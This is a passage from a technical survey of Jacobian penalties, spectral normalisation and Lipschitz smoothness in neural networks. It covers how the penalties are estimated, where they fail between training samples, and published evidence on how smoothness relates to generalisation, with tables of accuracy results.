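Here J_f is the Jacobian of the scores, J is the Jacobian of the embedding, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Unlike a penalty on the loss gradient, a penalty on J_f still applies when the network is confident and correct, but it ignores feature changes that W_h maps to zero. With 512 features and 10 classes, W_h maps at least 502 mutually perpendicular directions to zero. Only a penalty on J penalises changes in these directions, which matters if someone later trains a new head on the same features.

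Shui and colleagues penalise the embedding, but the training objective they give contains no limit on the head. Shrinking the features and enlarging the head's weights to match therefore lowers the penalty without changing the classifier's output, so a lower penalty does not necessarily mean that the classifier has become smoother.

Contractive auto-encoders brought the penalty to learned features. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, penalised the Jacobian of the encoder. If the encoder is a single sigmoid layer, h = sigmoid(Wx + b), its norm has a simple formula:

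‖J(x)‖_F² = ∑ᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))²·‖Wᵢ‖²,

where Wᵢ is row i of W. Training can lower this sum by shrinking the weights or by pushing the features towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. A feature at 0.99 contributes about 640 times less than a feature at 0.5 with the same weights. Pushing features to these extremes makes them flat at the training inputs but not necessarily in between.

### Estimating the norm from one random vector

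Deeper networks have no such shortcut. One backward pass gives the gradient of a single number with respect to the input, so computing the whole Jacobian takes C passes, where C is the number of outputs the penalty covers (classes for J_f, features for J). For the features of ResNet-18, a standard image network, that is 512 passes. Memory is also a problem. In *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020), the Jacobians of a convolutional network for only 10 inputs took 16 GB.

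Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, describe how the computation required for the Jacobian penalty limited its use. Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian of the scores in 2014, but thought it required too much computation and penalised each layer separately instead. Sokolić and colleagues computed the full Jacobian exactly, but also penalised layers separately when there were many classes. Varga and colleagues replaced the exact computation with random projections in 2017, and Hoffman and colleagues then analysed how accurate these are.

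To derive the estimator, draw a vector v uniformly from the unit sphere in C dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/C. The product of two different coordinates averages zero, because v is equally likely with the sign of one coordinate flipped. In matrix form, E[vvᵀ] = I/C. Writing Tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, we get

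E‖vᵀJ‖² = E[vᵀJJᵀv] = Tr(JJᵀ·E[vvᵀ]) = Tr(JJᵀ)/C = ‖J‖_F²/C,

and therefore ‖J‖_F² = C·E‖vᵀJ‖². A single random v gives an estimate that is correct on average. At each update, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and keep the outputs z.
2. For each input, draw C independent normal numbers and rescale them to a vector v of length 1.
3. Compute the single number v·z and differentiate it with respect to the input, which gives vᵀJ.
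4. Average C·‖vᵀJ‖² over the batch, multiply by λ/2 and add the result to the loss.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, including through step 3.

One formula in the paper by Hoffman and colleagues omits the factor C, though their algorithm includes it. Omitting C would make a penalty on 512 features 512 times weaker for the same λ.

Hoffman and colleagues also show that the variance of the estimate is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times its squared mean. The maximum occurs when J stretches only one direction. With ten outputs, a single estimate then has a typical error of 122%, but averaging over 100 similar inputs reduces this to 12%. If J stretches all C output directions equally, the estimate is exact for every v. Trained networks fall in between. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, measured ‖J_f‖_F²/‖J_f‖₂²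 for a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and found an average of 32. At an input with this ratio, the typical error of one estimate is at most about 20%, by the variance formula.

In an MNIST experiment with batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues got almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm whether they used one random vector, three, or the exact computation. Training with one vector took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

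The random vector can also go on the input side, because the average squared length of Jv gives the same norm. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) prefers the output side, which reuses training's forward pass, while the input side requires another one. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses input-side vectors and suggests random signs for their entries, which give the smallest variance among vectors with independent entries. E[vvᵀ] is then I, so the factor C is not needed.

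Batch normalisation complicates step 3. During training it makes each image's features depend on the other images in the batch, so the backward pass includes their slopes too. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating the batch's means and variances as constants when computing the penalty.

### The same penalty from noisy inputs

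Small random noise in the inputs can replace the Jacobian computation. Suppose ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input coordinate. If σ is small, the noise moves the features by about Jε, and since E[εεᵀ] = σ²I,

E‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖² ≈ E‖Jε‖² = Tr(J·E[εεᵀ]·Jᵀ) = σ²‖J(x)‖_F².

Penalising the change in the features under small input noise therefore has nearly the same effect as penalising the Jacobian. It takes one more forward pass and no second derivatives. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) concludes from this that penalising the change also penalises the Lipschitz constant, but the derivation covers only the slopes at the sampled inputs.

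Training on noisy inputs with their original labels has a related effect. For squared error, the average loss becomes

E‖f(x + ε) − y‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + σ²‖J_f(x)‖_F² + σ²·(f(x) − y)·Δf(x),

where Δf(x) contains, for each output, the sum of its second derivatives with respect to the input coordinates. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, points out that the second-derivative term has no lower limit, so minimising this formula directly can cause problems. If f(x) equals the average label at x, the term averages to zero and leaves only the Jacobian penalty. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) uses noise and an explicit Jacobian penalty together, and reports smoother outputs for little extra computation.

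With cross-entropy, noise is a weaker substitute. Apart from a term with second derivatives of f, it adds about

½σ²·Tr(J_fᵀ·H·J_f),

where H is the Hessian of the loss, its matrix of second derivatives, with respect to the scores. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) analyses noise in the hidden layers as well, again in terms of Jacobians and this Hessian. With two classes, H is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one with 99% confidence. Noisy training thus does little about steep slopes at inputs the network already classifies confidently, but the Jacobian penalty still reduces them.

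### What the penalty bounds, and the gaps between samples

The Jacobian penalty guarantees only a limit on how many training inputs can have steep slopes. Suppose training reduces the average of ‖J(x)‖_F² over the training inputs to A. Then at most a fraction 1/k² of these inputs can have a Frobenius norm of k√A or more. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm, which is the steepest slope at an input, so if A = 1, at most 1% of the training inputs can have slopes of 10 or more.

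It also does not fix A in advance, because training balances the penalty against the rest of the loss. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs*, illustrate this with a critic that estimates a Wasserstein distance W and should have a Lipschitz constant of 1. With constant k, the critic can reach a value of kW, so training with a penalty of strength ρ maximises

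kW − (ρ/2)(k − 1)².

The maximum is at k = 1 + W/ρ, so for W = 50 and ρ = 10 the critic has a Lipschitz constant of 6. A classifier's slopes likewise settle where the gain from making features steeper equals the increase in the penalty.

The Frobenius norm can overstate the steepest slope at an input by up to the square root of the Jacobian's rank. In the CIFAR-100 network of Tsyganov and colleagues, the average ratio between the squares of these two quantities is 32, so the norm overstates the slope by a factor of about 5.7, out of a possible 10. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a step in a random direction changes the scores by about ‖J_f‖_F/√3072 times the step's length, roughly a tenth of the change from an equal step in the worst direction. The penalty is therefore a good measure of the response to random noise but only a loose measure of the worst case.

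Between the samples it sets no limit at all. Let the training inputs be 0 and 1, and let

φ(x) = sigmoid(100(x − 0.5)).

The slope of φ is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at both training inputs, so its average squared slope there is practically zero, but its slope at the midpoint is 25, which is its Lipschitz constant. The line φ(x) = x gives almost the same features at 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its average squared slope is also 1. The penalty is therefore lower for the function whose Lipschitz constant is 25 times larger. Any function that rises from 0 to 1 over this interval must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere, but it can lower the penalty by rising where there are no samples. The steep part can even be close to a training input. For example, sigmoid(100(x − 0.1)) has a slope of only 0.0045 at x = 0 but 25 at x = 0.1.

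With ReLUs, the gradient of the penalty may be zero. The function ReLU(100(x − 0.49)) − ReLU(100(x − 0.5)) has zero slope at 0 and 1. Because the penalty is the square of the slope, its gradient with respect to the weights is also zero there. In any ReLU network, the biases affect the Jacobian only by determining which units are active, so the penalty has zero gradient with respect to the biases almost everywhere and jumps when a unit switches on or off. Etmann analyses these jumps and argues that they are not a big problem for training in practice. This argument concerns optimisation and gives no bound on the slopes between samples.

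Larger noise samples the function at points too far from the input for the Jacobian to describe. In the sigmoid example, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the input 0 past the midpoint about three times in ten million, but noise with σ = 0.5 does so 16% of the time. This is much less effective in high dimensions, because noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR image by about 5.5 in total but typically only 0.1 along the line towards any particular other image.

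*Higher Order Contractive auto-encoder* (2011) adds a penalty on the encoder's second derivatives to keep the features stable farther from each sample. This would not help with the sigmoid, because its second derivative is also nearly zero at both training inputs.

In a real network the same weights process every input, which makes it harder to confine steep slopes to the gaps. Johansson and colleagues searched in random directions around each validation image for the nearest point where the predicted class changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the average distance to that point was larger with a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius or spectral norm than with other methods. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the distances were similar for all the regularised networks.

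### Penalising mixtures of training inputs

Shui and colleagues try to close the gaps by measuring slopes at mixtures of training inputs. They draw one input from each of the T training environments and combine them into

x̃ = γ₁x₁ + … + γ_T·x_T,

where the random weights γ are not negative and add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution that makes every such combination equally likely. The term added to the loss is the average of ‖J(x̃)‖_F, multiplied by a coefficient.

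If the inputs 0 and 1 in the sigmoid example come from different environments, x̃ is spread evenly between them. The slope exceeds 1 on about 9% of the interval, so about six points in a batch of 64 mixtures fall in the steep part.

However, Shui and colleagues penalise the norm rather than its square. The average slope of a rising function over the interval from 0 to 1 is φ(1) − φ(0). This is 1 for both the sigmoid and the straight line, so the penalty favours neither. The average squared slope is 16.7 for the sigmoid and 1 for the line, so a squared penalty would favour the line. With more dimensions, the Frobenius norm also includes slopes perpendicular to the line between two inputs. Along that line, though, the average slope still depends only on the length of the path that the features take, not on how suddenly they move.

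The mixtures also differ from the inputs the network will receive in use. The photograph experiments of Shui and colleagues use three training environments, so only about 3% of mixtures give any one image a weight above 0.9. The rest look like double or triple exposures. The mixed images can come from different classes, so many mixtures lie between two classes, where useful features have to change.

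All mixtures lie in the convex hull of the training inputs, and a limit on the slope everywhere in the hull would bound the Lipschitz constant on the data. But the penalty penalises only the average slope over part of the hull, and it never uses mixtures of two inputs from the same environment. Inputs from a new environment can also lie outside the hull, for example if its photographs are darker than any in training.

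Critics that estimate Wasserstein distances often use a similar penalty at mixtures of real and generated images. Zhou and colleagues prove that limiting the critic's slope along the lines between real and generated images is enough for the best critic to point generated images towards real ones. Their proof needs samples from both distributions, but domain generalisation has no samples from the new environment.

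### Other norms and layer-wise penalties

A penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm targets the direction in which the embedding stretches its input most. For a linear embedding with singular values 2, 1 and 0.5, a gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared spectral norm reduces the largest value to 1.8 and leaves the others unchanged. The same step on half the squared Frobenius norm shrinks all three by 10%, to 1.8, 0.9 and 0.45, as weight decay would.

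In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil and colleagues propose power iteration on the Jacobian of the whole network, alternately computing Jv and uᵀJ. Johansson and colleagues simplify this for ReLU networks, which are linear as long as the same units stay active. To compute Jv, they pass v through the layers without biases, keeping active exactly the units that the input x activates. Unlike a layer's weight matrix, the Jacobian changes with the input, so they start from a new random vector each time. They found one iteration accurate enough. Their method took slightly longer than penalising the layers' spectral norms, but was about 100 times faster than computing the Jacobian's norm exactly. "Exact" in their title refers to the spectral norm at a given input, which can be far below the network's Lipschitz constant.

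Tsyganov and colleagues penalise how strongly the class scores respond to the single input value that affects them most, such as one colour value of one pixel. They estimate the sensitivity to every input value using random vectors, then pick the input value with the largest estimate and compute its sensitivity exactly. An older power method for finding this maximum can get stuck on the wrong entry. For the matrix diag(2, 1), it returns 1 instead of 2 about 30% of the time. Each matrix product takes about as much compute as a backward pass, so they also tried applying the penalty only once every few updates.

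Zhou and colleagues object that an ordinary penalty also flattens the function where it is less steep, although only the steepest slope determines the Lipschitz constant. They therefore penalise only the largest gradient in each batch. To limit the slope more strictly, they add a second term whose coefficient increases as long as that gradient is too large, but this still limits the slope only at the inputs they sample.

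Layer-wise penalties avoid double backpropagation altogether. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, uses

(1/D)·∑ₗ ∑ᵢ s′(zₗᵢ)²·‖Wₗᵢ‖²,

where D is the number of layers, zₗᵢ is the input to unit i in layer l, s′ is the slope of the activation function and Wₗᵢ contains the unit's incoming weights. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian, so this is the contractive auto-encoder's formula applied to every layer. With ReLUs, s′ is 1 for active units and 0 for the others, and the penalty becomes weight decay on the active units alone.

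A layer-wise penalty can be large even when the embedding preserves distances. Together, the layers diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) leave positive inputs unchanged, so their combined Jacobian has a squared Frobenius norm of 2, but each layer's is 4.25. Hoffman and colleagues object that layer-wise penalties restrict a network more than a penalty on the whole Jacobian, and cite reports of lower accuracy on clean data. But small layer Jacobians keep the Jacobians between hidden layers small, which brings the method closer to the assumptions of Wei and Ma's generalisation bound.

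### Spectral normalisation and the Jacobian penalty compared

On the half-moon data, Rosca and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty, the single-output version of a Jacobian penalty. They divided the plane into small neighbourhoods and searched each one on a grid for the local Lipschitz constant. The gradient penalty mainly reduced it around the training points and left the layers' spectral norms fairly free, while spectral normalisation reduced it across the whole plane. The two methods, in their standard forms, differ as follows:

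| | Spectral normalisation | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limit holds | At all inputs, if every layer has a valid finite bound | At the sampled inputs, on average |
| Norm it limits | Spectral norm of each weight matrix, and through these the product bound | Frobenius norm of the whole embedding's Jacobian |
| Hard or soft control | Hard, apart from small errors in power iteration | Soft: the final slopes depend on λ and the rest of the loss |
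| Dependence on data | None: the limit is the same for any data set | Strong: it depends on which inputs training samples |
| Extra cost | One round of power iteration per layer and update, whatever the batch size | One more backward pass per random vector, plus differentiation through it; about 1.3 to 2 times the ordinary training time in the tests by Hoffman and colleagues |
| Typical failure | Makes the network much flatter than the limit requires, or gives a false bound if the computation uses reshaped kernels or ignores skip connections | Leaves steep changes between samples, or falls because the features shrink while the head's weights grow |

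## Measurements of smoothness and test error across trained networks

Ordinary training limits neither the product bound nor the slopes at the data, so measurements of ordinarily trained networks can show how much the two differ and whether either correlates with test error. Researchers have mostly measured whole classifiers, including the head, rather than embeddings alone.

### The gap between the product bound and actual slopes

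The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is out of reach, but it must lie between the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input tried and the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, compared the two on small ReLU networks. When inputs have only two coordinates, a grid search over the plane finds the constant almost exactly. For MNIST digits they used simulated annealing, a random search that can miss the steepest point, so the true gaps there may be smaller than these:

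| Network | Product bound | Largest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two inputs, 4 layers | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Fully connected, two inputs, 7 layers | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| Fully connected, two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,100 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 43.6 | 280 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 |

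The product bound grows with depth far faster than the network's actual slopes, because the layers' directions of greatest stretch rarely line up. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction, chosen at random. Each ReLU between layers then reduces the Lipschitz constant to about 1/π of what the product bound assumes, so for ten layers the bound is about 30,000 times too large.

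They also propose a tighter bound, SeqLip, which takes the layers in pairs and searches for the pattern of active ReLUs that stretches the input most. In the ten-layer network with two inputs, it lowers the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still 144 times the true Lipschitz constant. The bound remains loose partly because SeqLip picks the worst pattern for each layer separately, even though there may be no single input that produces all of those patterns.

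Other methods estimate the Lipschitz constant much more accurately on small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses convex optimisation to bound the constant and reports bounds that nearly equal the true values for networks trained on MNIST. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) trained networks of increasing width on one synthetic data set. The exact constant rose only slightly with width, while the error of the faster estimates kept growing.

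On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the product bound is far too loose to indicate how steep the function is. Khromov and Singh, in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the bound for ResNet-50 exceeds the largest slope on 200,000 training images by about 40 orders of magnitude. The bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. For the smaller ResNet-18, the largest slope over the whole training set was about 279, according to their figures. Measuring the slope once for every ImageNet image takes almost as much computation as training the network.

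The largest slope on the data could far underestimate the Lipschitz constant if the network is much steeper elsewhere. Khromov and Singh searched for steeper points in several ways. They took the 1,000 images at which ResNet-18 is steepest and averaged them in pairs, and the slopes at these averages were less than twice as large. In six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, moving each image by up to 0.5 to make the network err changed the largest slope by at most 6%. They also trained a network on 45 points in the plane, where they could measure slopes across a dense grid. The largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 on the grid, compared with a product bound of 389.

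A classifier is thought to be steepest near its decision boundary, and some training points lie close to that boundary. The largest slope on the data is therefore a fair estimate of the Lipschitz constant for ordinary networks, but it is less reliable for networks trained with a Jacobian penalty, which can be steep between the training inputs.

### Width, training time and label noise

Wider networks have more parameters and can compute steeper functions, but beyond a certain width they end up smoother. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with these results for one random seed:

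| Width (channels in the first layer) | Largest slope on the training images |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

The network has as many parameters as there are training images when its width is between 11 and 12. Around that size, a network can only just fit the data and has little freedom in how to fit it. A wider network can fit the same images in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find a smoother fit.

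The test loss also rises and then falls as width increases, a pattern known as double descent. On CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, the product bound, the largest slope and the average slope all peaked near the same width as the test loss. But for fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a synthetic data set with 40 values per input, the product bound, unlike the test loss, seemed to start rising again at large widths.

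Networks become steeper during training. In a fully connected MNIST1D network of width 256, the largest slope grew by a factor of 63 during training, and the product bound grew by a factor of 66. At a width of 65,536, the factors were 40 and 10 respectively. Cross-entropy explains some of this growth, since it always rewards larger scores, but Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error.

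In ResNet-50, the product bound grows much faster than the largest slope late in training. According to the curves that Khromov and Singh fitted from epoch 60 onwards (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the largest slope had risen by a factor of 1.2 by epoch 90, and the bound by a factor of about 19. Someone tracking only the bound would conclude that the function was changing drastically.

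As label noise increases, networks first become steeper and then flatter. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained networks of 15 widths on each version. As long as a network can fit the wrong labels, adding more makes it steeper, because similar images need different outputs. Once there are too many for its size, it stops fitting them and becomes flatter. If the labels are purely random and the network cannot memorise any, its best prediction is the same for every input, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0. A very smooth network may therefore have learned nothing. Networks with many more parameters than examples fitted even random labels relatively smoothly.

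### Jacobian norms and the generalisation gap

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran the largest study of slopes and test error, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with widths from 1 to 65,536, depths from 2 to 65, five activation functions and five optimisers. They also ran a smaller experiment on other image datasets. To exclude networks that failed to fit the training data, they compared only configurations that classified all the training images correctly, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. This left 2,160 configurations for CIFAR-10.

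Averaging the Frobenius norm of a network's Jacobian over the test images requires no labels. Networks with a smaller average norm had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on every data set. The relationship also held in matched pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Both the gap and the norm were smaller with true labels than with random ones, with shifted and mirrored copies of the training images than without them, with ReLUs than with saturating activations, and with small batches than with the full training set.

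*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the finding to convolutional networks. Those whose outputs respond less to random changes in the input also have a lower test loss.

This looks like good evidence for the Jacobian penalty, but the Jacobian that Novak and colleagues measured belongs to the predicted probabilities, after the softmax. The norm of the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well, and they did not measure embeddings. The difference matters because the softmax is nearly flat wherever a network is confident. If all scores have similar slopes and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, their approximation for the norm is

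‖J‖_F ≈ (√M/(C − 1))·(1 − p)·√(C²p² + C − 2),

where p is the probability of the correct class, C is the number of classes and M is the mean squared slope of a single score. With ten classes and the same M, the norm is about 26 times larger at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.99. A network that hesitates on test images thus gets a large norm even if its scores are no steeper than those of a confident network. Since every network in the comparison fits its training data, hesitation on new images is itself a sign of errors. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect confidence rather than smoothness.

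Results for individual images are similar. Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones because the network gave the wrong class a high probability. Khromov and Singh computed the norms from the raw scores of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Misclassified images had large norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between an image's loss and its norm was only 0.03.

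### Spectral bounds with the wrong sign

Measures built from the weights are much worse at predicting the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, chose three values for each of seven training settings and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped every run at the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise help to predict the gap. Including repeats and runs on SVHN, a data set of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and computed over 40 measures.

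They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which compares networks two at a time. It is 1 if the network with the larger value always has the larger generalisation gap, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is always reversed. Besides a bound similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, the table shows two other measures. The path norm adds up squared products of weights along all routes from input to output, and sharpness reflects how small a change to the weights is enough to spoil the fit to the training data. In all rows but the last, only the named setting varies within each comparison:

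| Setting varied | Spectral bound | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.76 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.67 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| All networks together | −0.54 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The spectral bound's correlation with the gap has the wrong sign in every row. The overall value of −0.54 means that, of two networks picked at random, the one with the larger bound has the smaller gap about 77% of the time. Jiang and colleagues varied parts of the bound, for example by using zero instead of the initial weights as the reference point, but the correlation stayed negative.

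The depth row is the easiest to understand, because deeper networks in this collection generalised better and every extra layer adds a factor to the product. The gaps in the first table of this section suggest that the product is a poor measure of how steep the deeper networks are.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a similar case. More dropout usually shrinks the generalisation gap, and in the networks of Jiang and colleagues it went with a larger spectral bound. But when Khromov and Singh increased dropout in a ResNet-20, the largest slope on the data fell. The architectures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how the bound can rise while the function gets smoother. The wrong sign of the bound's relationship with the generalisation gap is therefore evidence against the bound as a measure, but hardly counts against smoothness itself.

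Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages like these hide failures, and that a theory has not explained generalisation if it is right on average but reliably wrong for some change of setting. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one setting, such as depth 3 against depth 4. For each comparison, they counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change, leaving out comparisons in which the generalisation gaps differed by no more than random noise.

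Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every random seed in at least one comparison. Spectral measures did poorly even on average, as Jiang and colleagues had also found. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but in small, shallow networks some products of Frobenius norms rose with the amount of data while the generalisation gap shrank. The measures were hard to judge on changes in width. Only 328 of 4,000 such comparisons survived the noise filter, because all the networks had far more parameters than they needed and width hardly affected the gap.

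Some results depend on which networks are trained. Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did, where the spectral bound of Jiang and colleagues had scored −0.67. Most of the networks in the earlier study, by Jiang and colleagues, used dropout, while none in the later one did. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

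### Shifted test data

Novak, Jiang, Dziugaite and their colleagues all took test images from the training distribution, so we cannot assume that their correlations hold under distribution shift. In one experiment, Khromov and Singh added Gaussian noise to MNIST1D inputs and found that the largest slope hardly changed. This supports using the largest slope on the data to estimate the Lipschitz constant nearby, but random noise is a mild shift that adds no new backgrounds and does not change which features predict the label.

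When a spurious feature is involved, slopes can rank networks the wrong way round. Take again the two linear classifiers from the example of a smooth shortcut, one with weights (0.1, 0.3), which relies mainly on the spurious feature, and one with weights (1, 0), which uses only the core feature. Both have a training margin of 1 and therefore the same training loss. Suppose a sigmoid turns each score into a probability. Its slope in the input is p(1 − p) times the length of the weight vector:

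| Weights | Slope on training data | Slope on shifted data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |

The first classifier would score better on the measure of Novak and colleagues, and computing that measure on unlabelled data from the new environment would not reveal that this ranking is wrong. Any correlation between smoothness and accuracy under shift would have to come from the kind of shift and the kind of features that networks happen to learn, and one would have to measure it separately for each kind of shift and feature.

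### Common causes

Even a strong correlation on ordinary test data does not show that smoothness improves generalisation. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two cases. A training setting may lower a measure, which then reduces the generalisation gap. Or the setting may affect the measure and the gap directly, in which case lowering the measure by some other means would not reduce the gap.

Many settings could act in the second way. Training on shifted and mirrored images teaches a network to give a cat the same label wherever it is in the picture and whichever way it faces. This helps on new photographs and also flattens the function in some directions. Khromov and Singh found smaller slopes with more weight decay and with more dropout, and both methods change much else about training.

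*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* reports that the sensitivity of an untrained network already predicts its test loss after training. An untrained network has learned no features, so its sensitivity must reflect something about the architecture and initial weights. This is useful for choosing an architecture, but it does not show that reducing a given network's sensitivity would help it generalise.

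More training data can make a network steeper, even though it normally lowers test error. In Khromov and Singh's MNIST1D networks, the largest slope grew roughly as n^0.37, where n is the number of training examples, so going from 100 to 4,000 examples made the network nearly four times steeper. Someone who compared only networks trained on different amounts of data would probably conclude that steep networks generalise better, when the extra examples had caused both the steepness and the accuracy.

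Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a measure that is plainly an effect. A support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1. If the classes lie far apart, this vector is short and the classifier also does well on new data, so the vector's length can be used in a valid bound on the error. But multiplying the finished vector by 10 changes no prediction, so its length is informative only because the data and the training rule produced it.

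Jiang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, which removes some false correlations. They calculate that a measure that recorded only depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would score 0.36 over all their networks but only 0.11 when scored separately for each of the seven settings and then averaged. The spectral bound still scores −0.43 on that average. However, the method cannot separate smoothness from other effects of the same setting. Changing dropout, for example, alters the slopes along with everything else that dropout affects.

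The alternative is to impose smoothness during training and see whether test error falls. Jiang and colleagues warn that a negative result would also be ambiguous, because the added term might make the loss harder to minimise, or ordinary gradient descent might already keep the measure low without it. Slopes fall as width increases, which suggests that gradient descent does keep the measure low in large networks. Khromov and Singh offer this as a possible reason why explicit Lipschitz constraints have had little practical use outside a few special areas.

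## Training experiments tested on the training distribution

Researchers train the same network on the same data with and without a smoothness constraint, then compare accuracy on held-out examples from the same distribution. Changes in accuracy range from a small loss to a gain of about ten percentage points, with the largest gains on small training sets. Most experiments constrain the whole classifier, including the head, rather than the embedding alone.

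### Limits on the weights

Yoshida and Miyato compared their penalty on the layers' spectral norms with weight decay, adversarial training and no regulariser. They trained each network with batches of 64 images and again with batches of 4,096. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but the resulting networks usually do worse on new data. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

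| Network and data | Batch size | No regulariser | Weight decay | Spectral norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
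| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

With batches of 64, the penalty gave higher accuracy than weight decay in two cases and lower accuracy in two. With batches of 4,096, it gave higher accuracy in all four, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. However, the large-batch networks with the penalty were always less accurate than the small-batch networks with weight decay, so the penalty recovered only part of the accuracy lost with large batches. Adversarial training, which adds images altered to raise the loss, did worse than the penalty throughout.

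Yoshida and Miyato favour limiting the weights because this reduces slopes at every input, including test inputs. In their DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the gradient of the loss on test images grew along with the generalisation gap, while the gradient on training images shrank. The shrinking gradient is weak evidence of smoothness, though, since confident correct predictions alone would cause it.

A hard cap on each layer's spectral norm did better than the penalty in most of the comparisons that Gouk and colleagues published in the journal version of their paper (2021). They used batch normalisation in every network and searched automatically for the best strength of each regulariser. These are their accuracies on photographs and house numbers:

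| Data | Network | None | Dropout | Spectral norm penalty | Spectral norm cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 65.5 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| SVHN | VGG | 96.9 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
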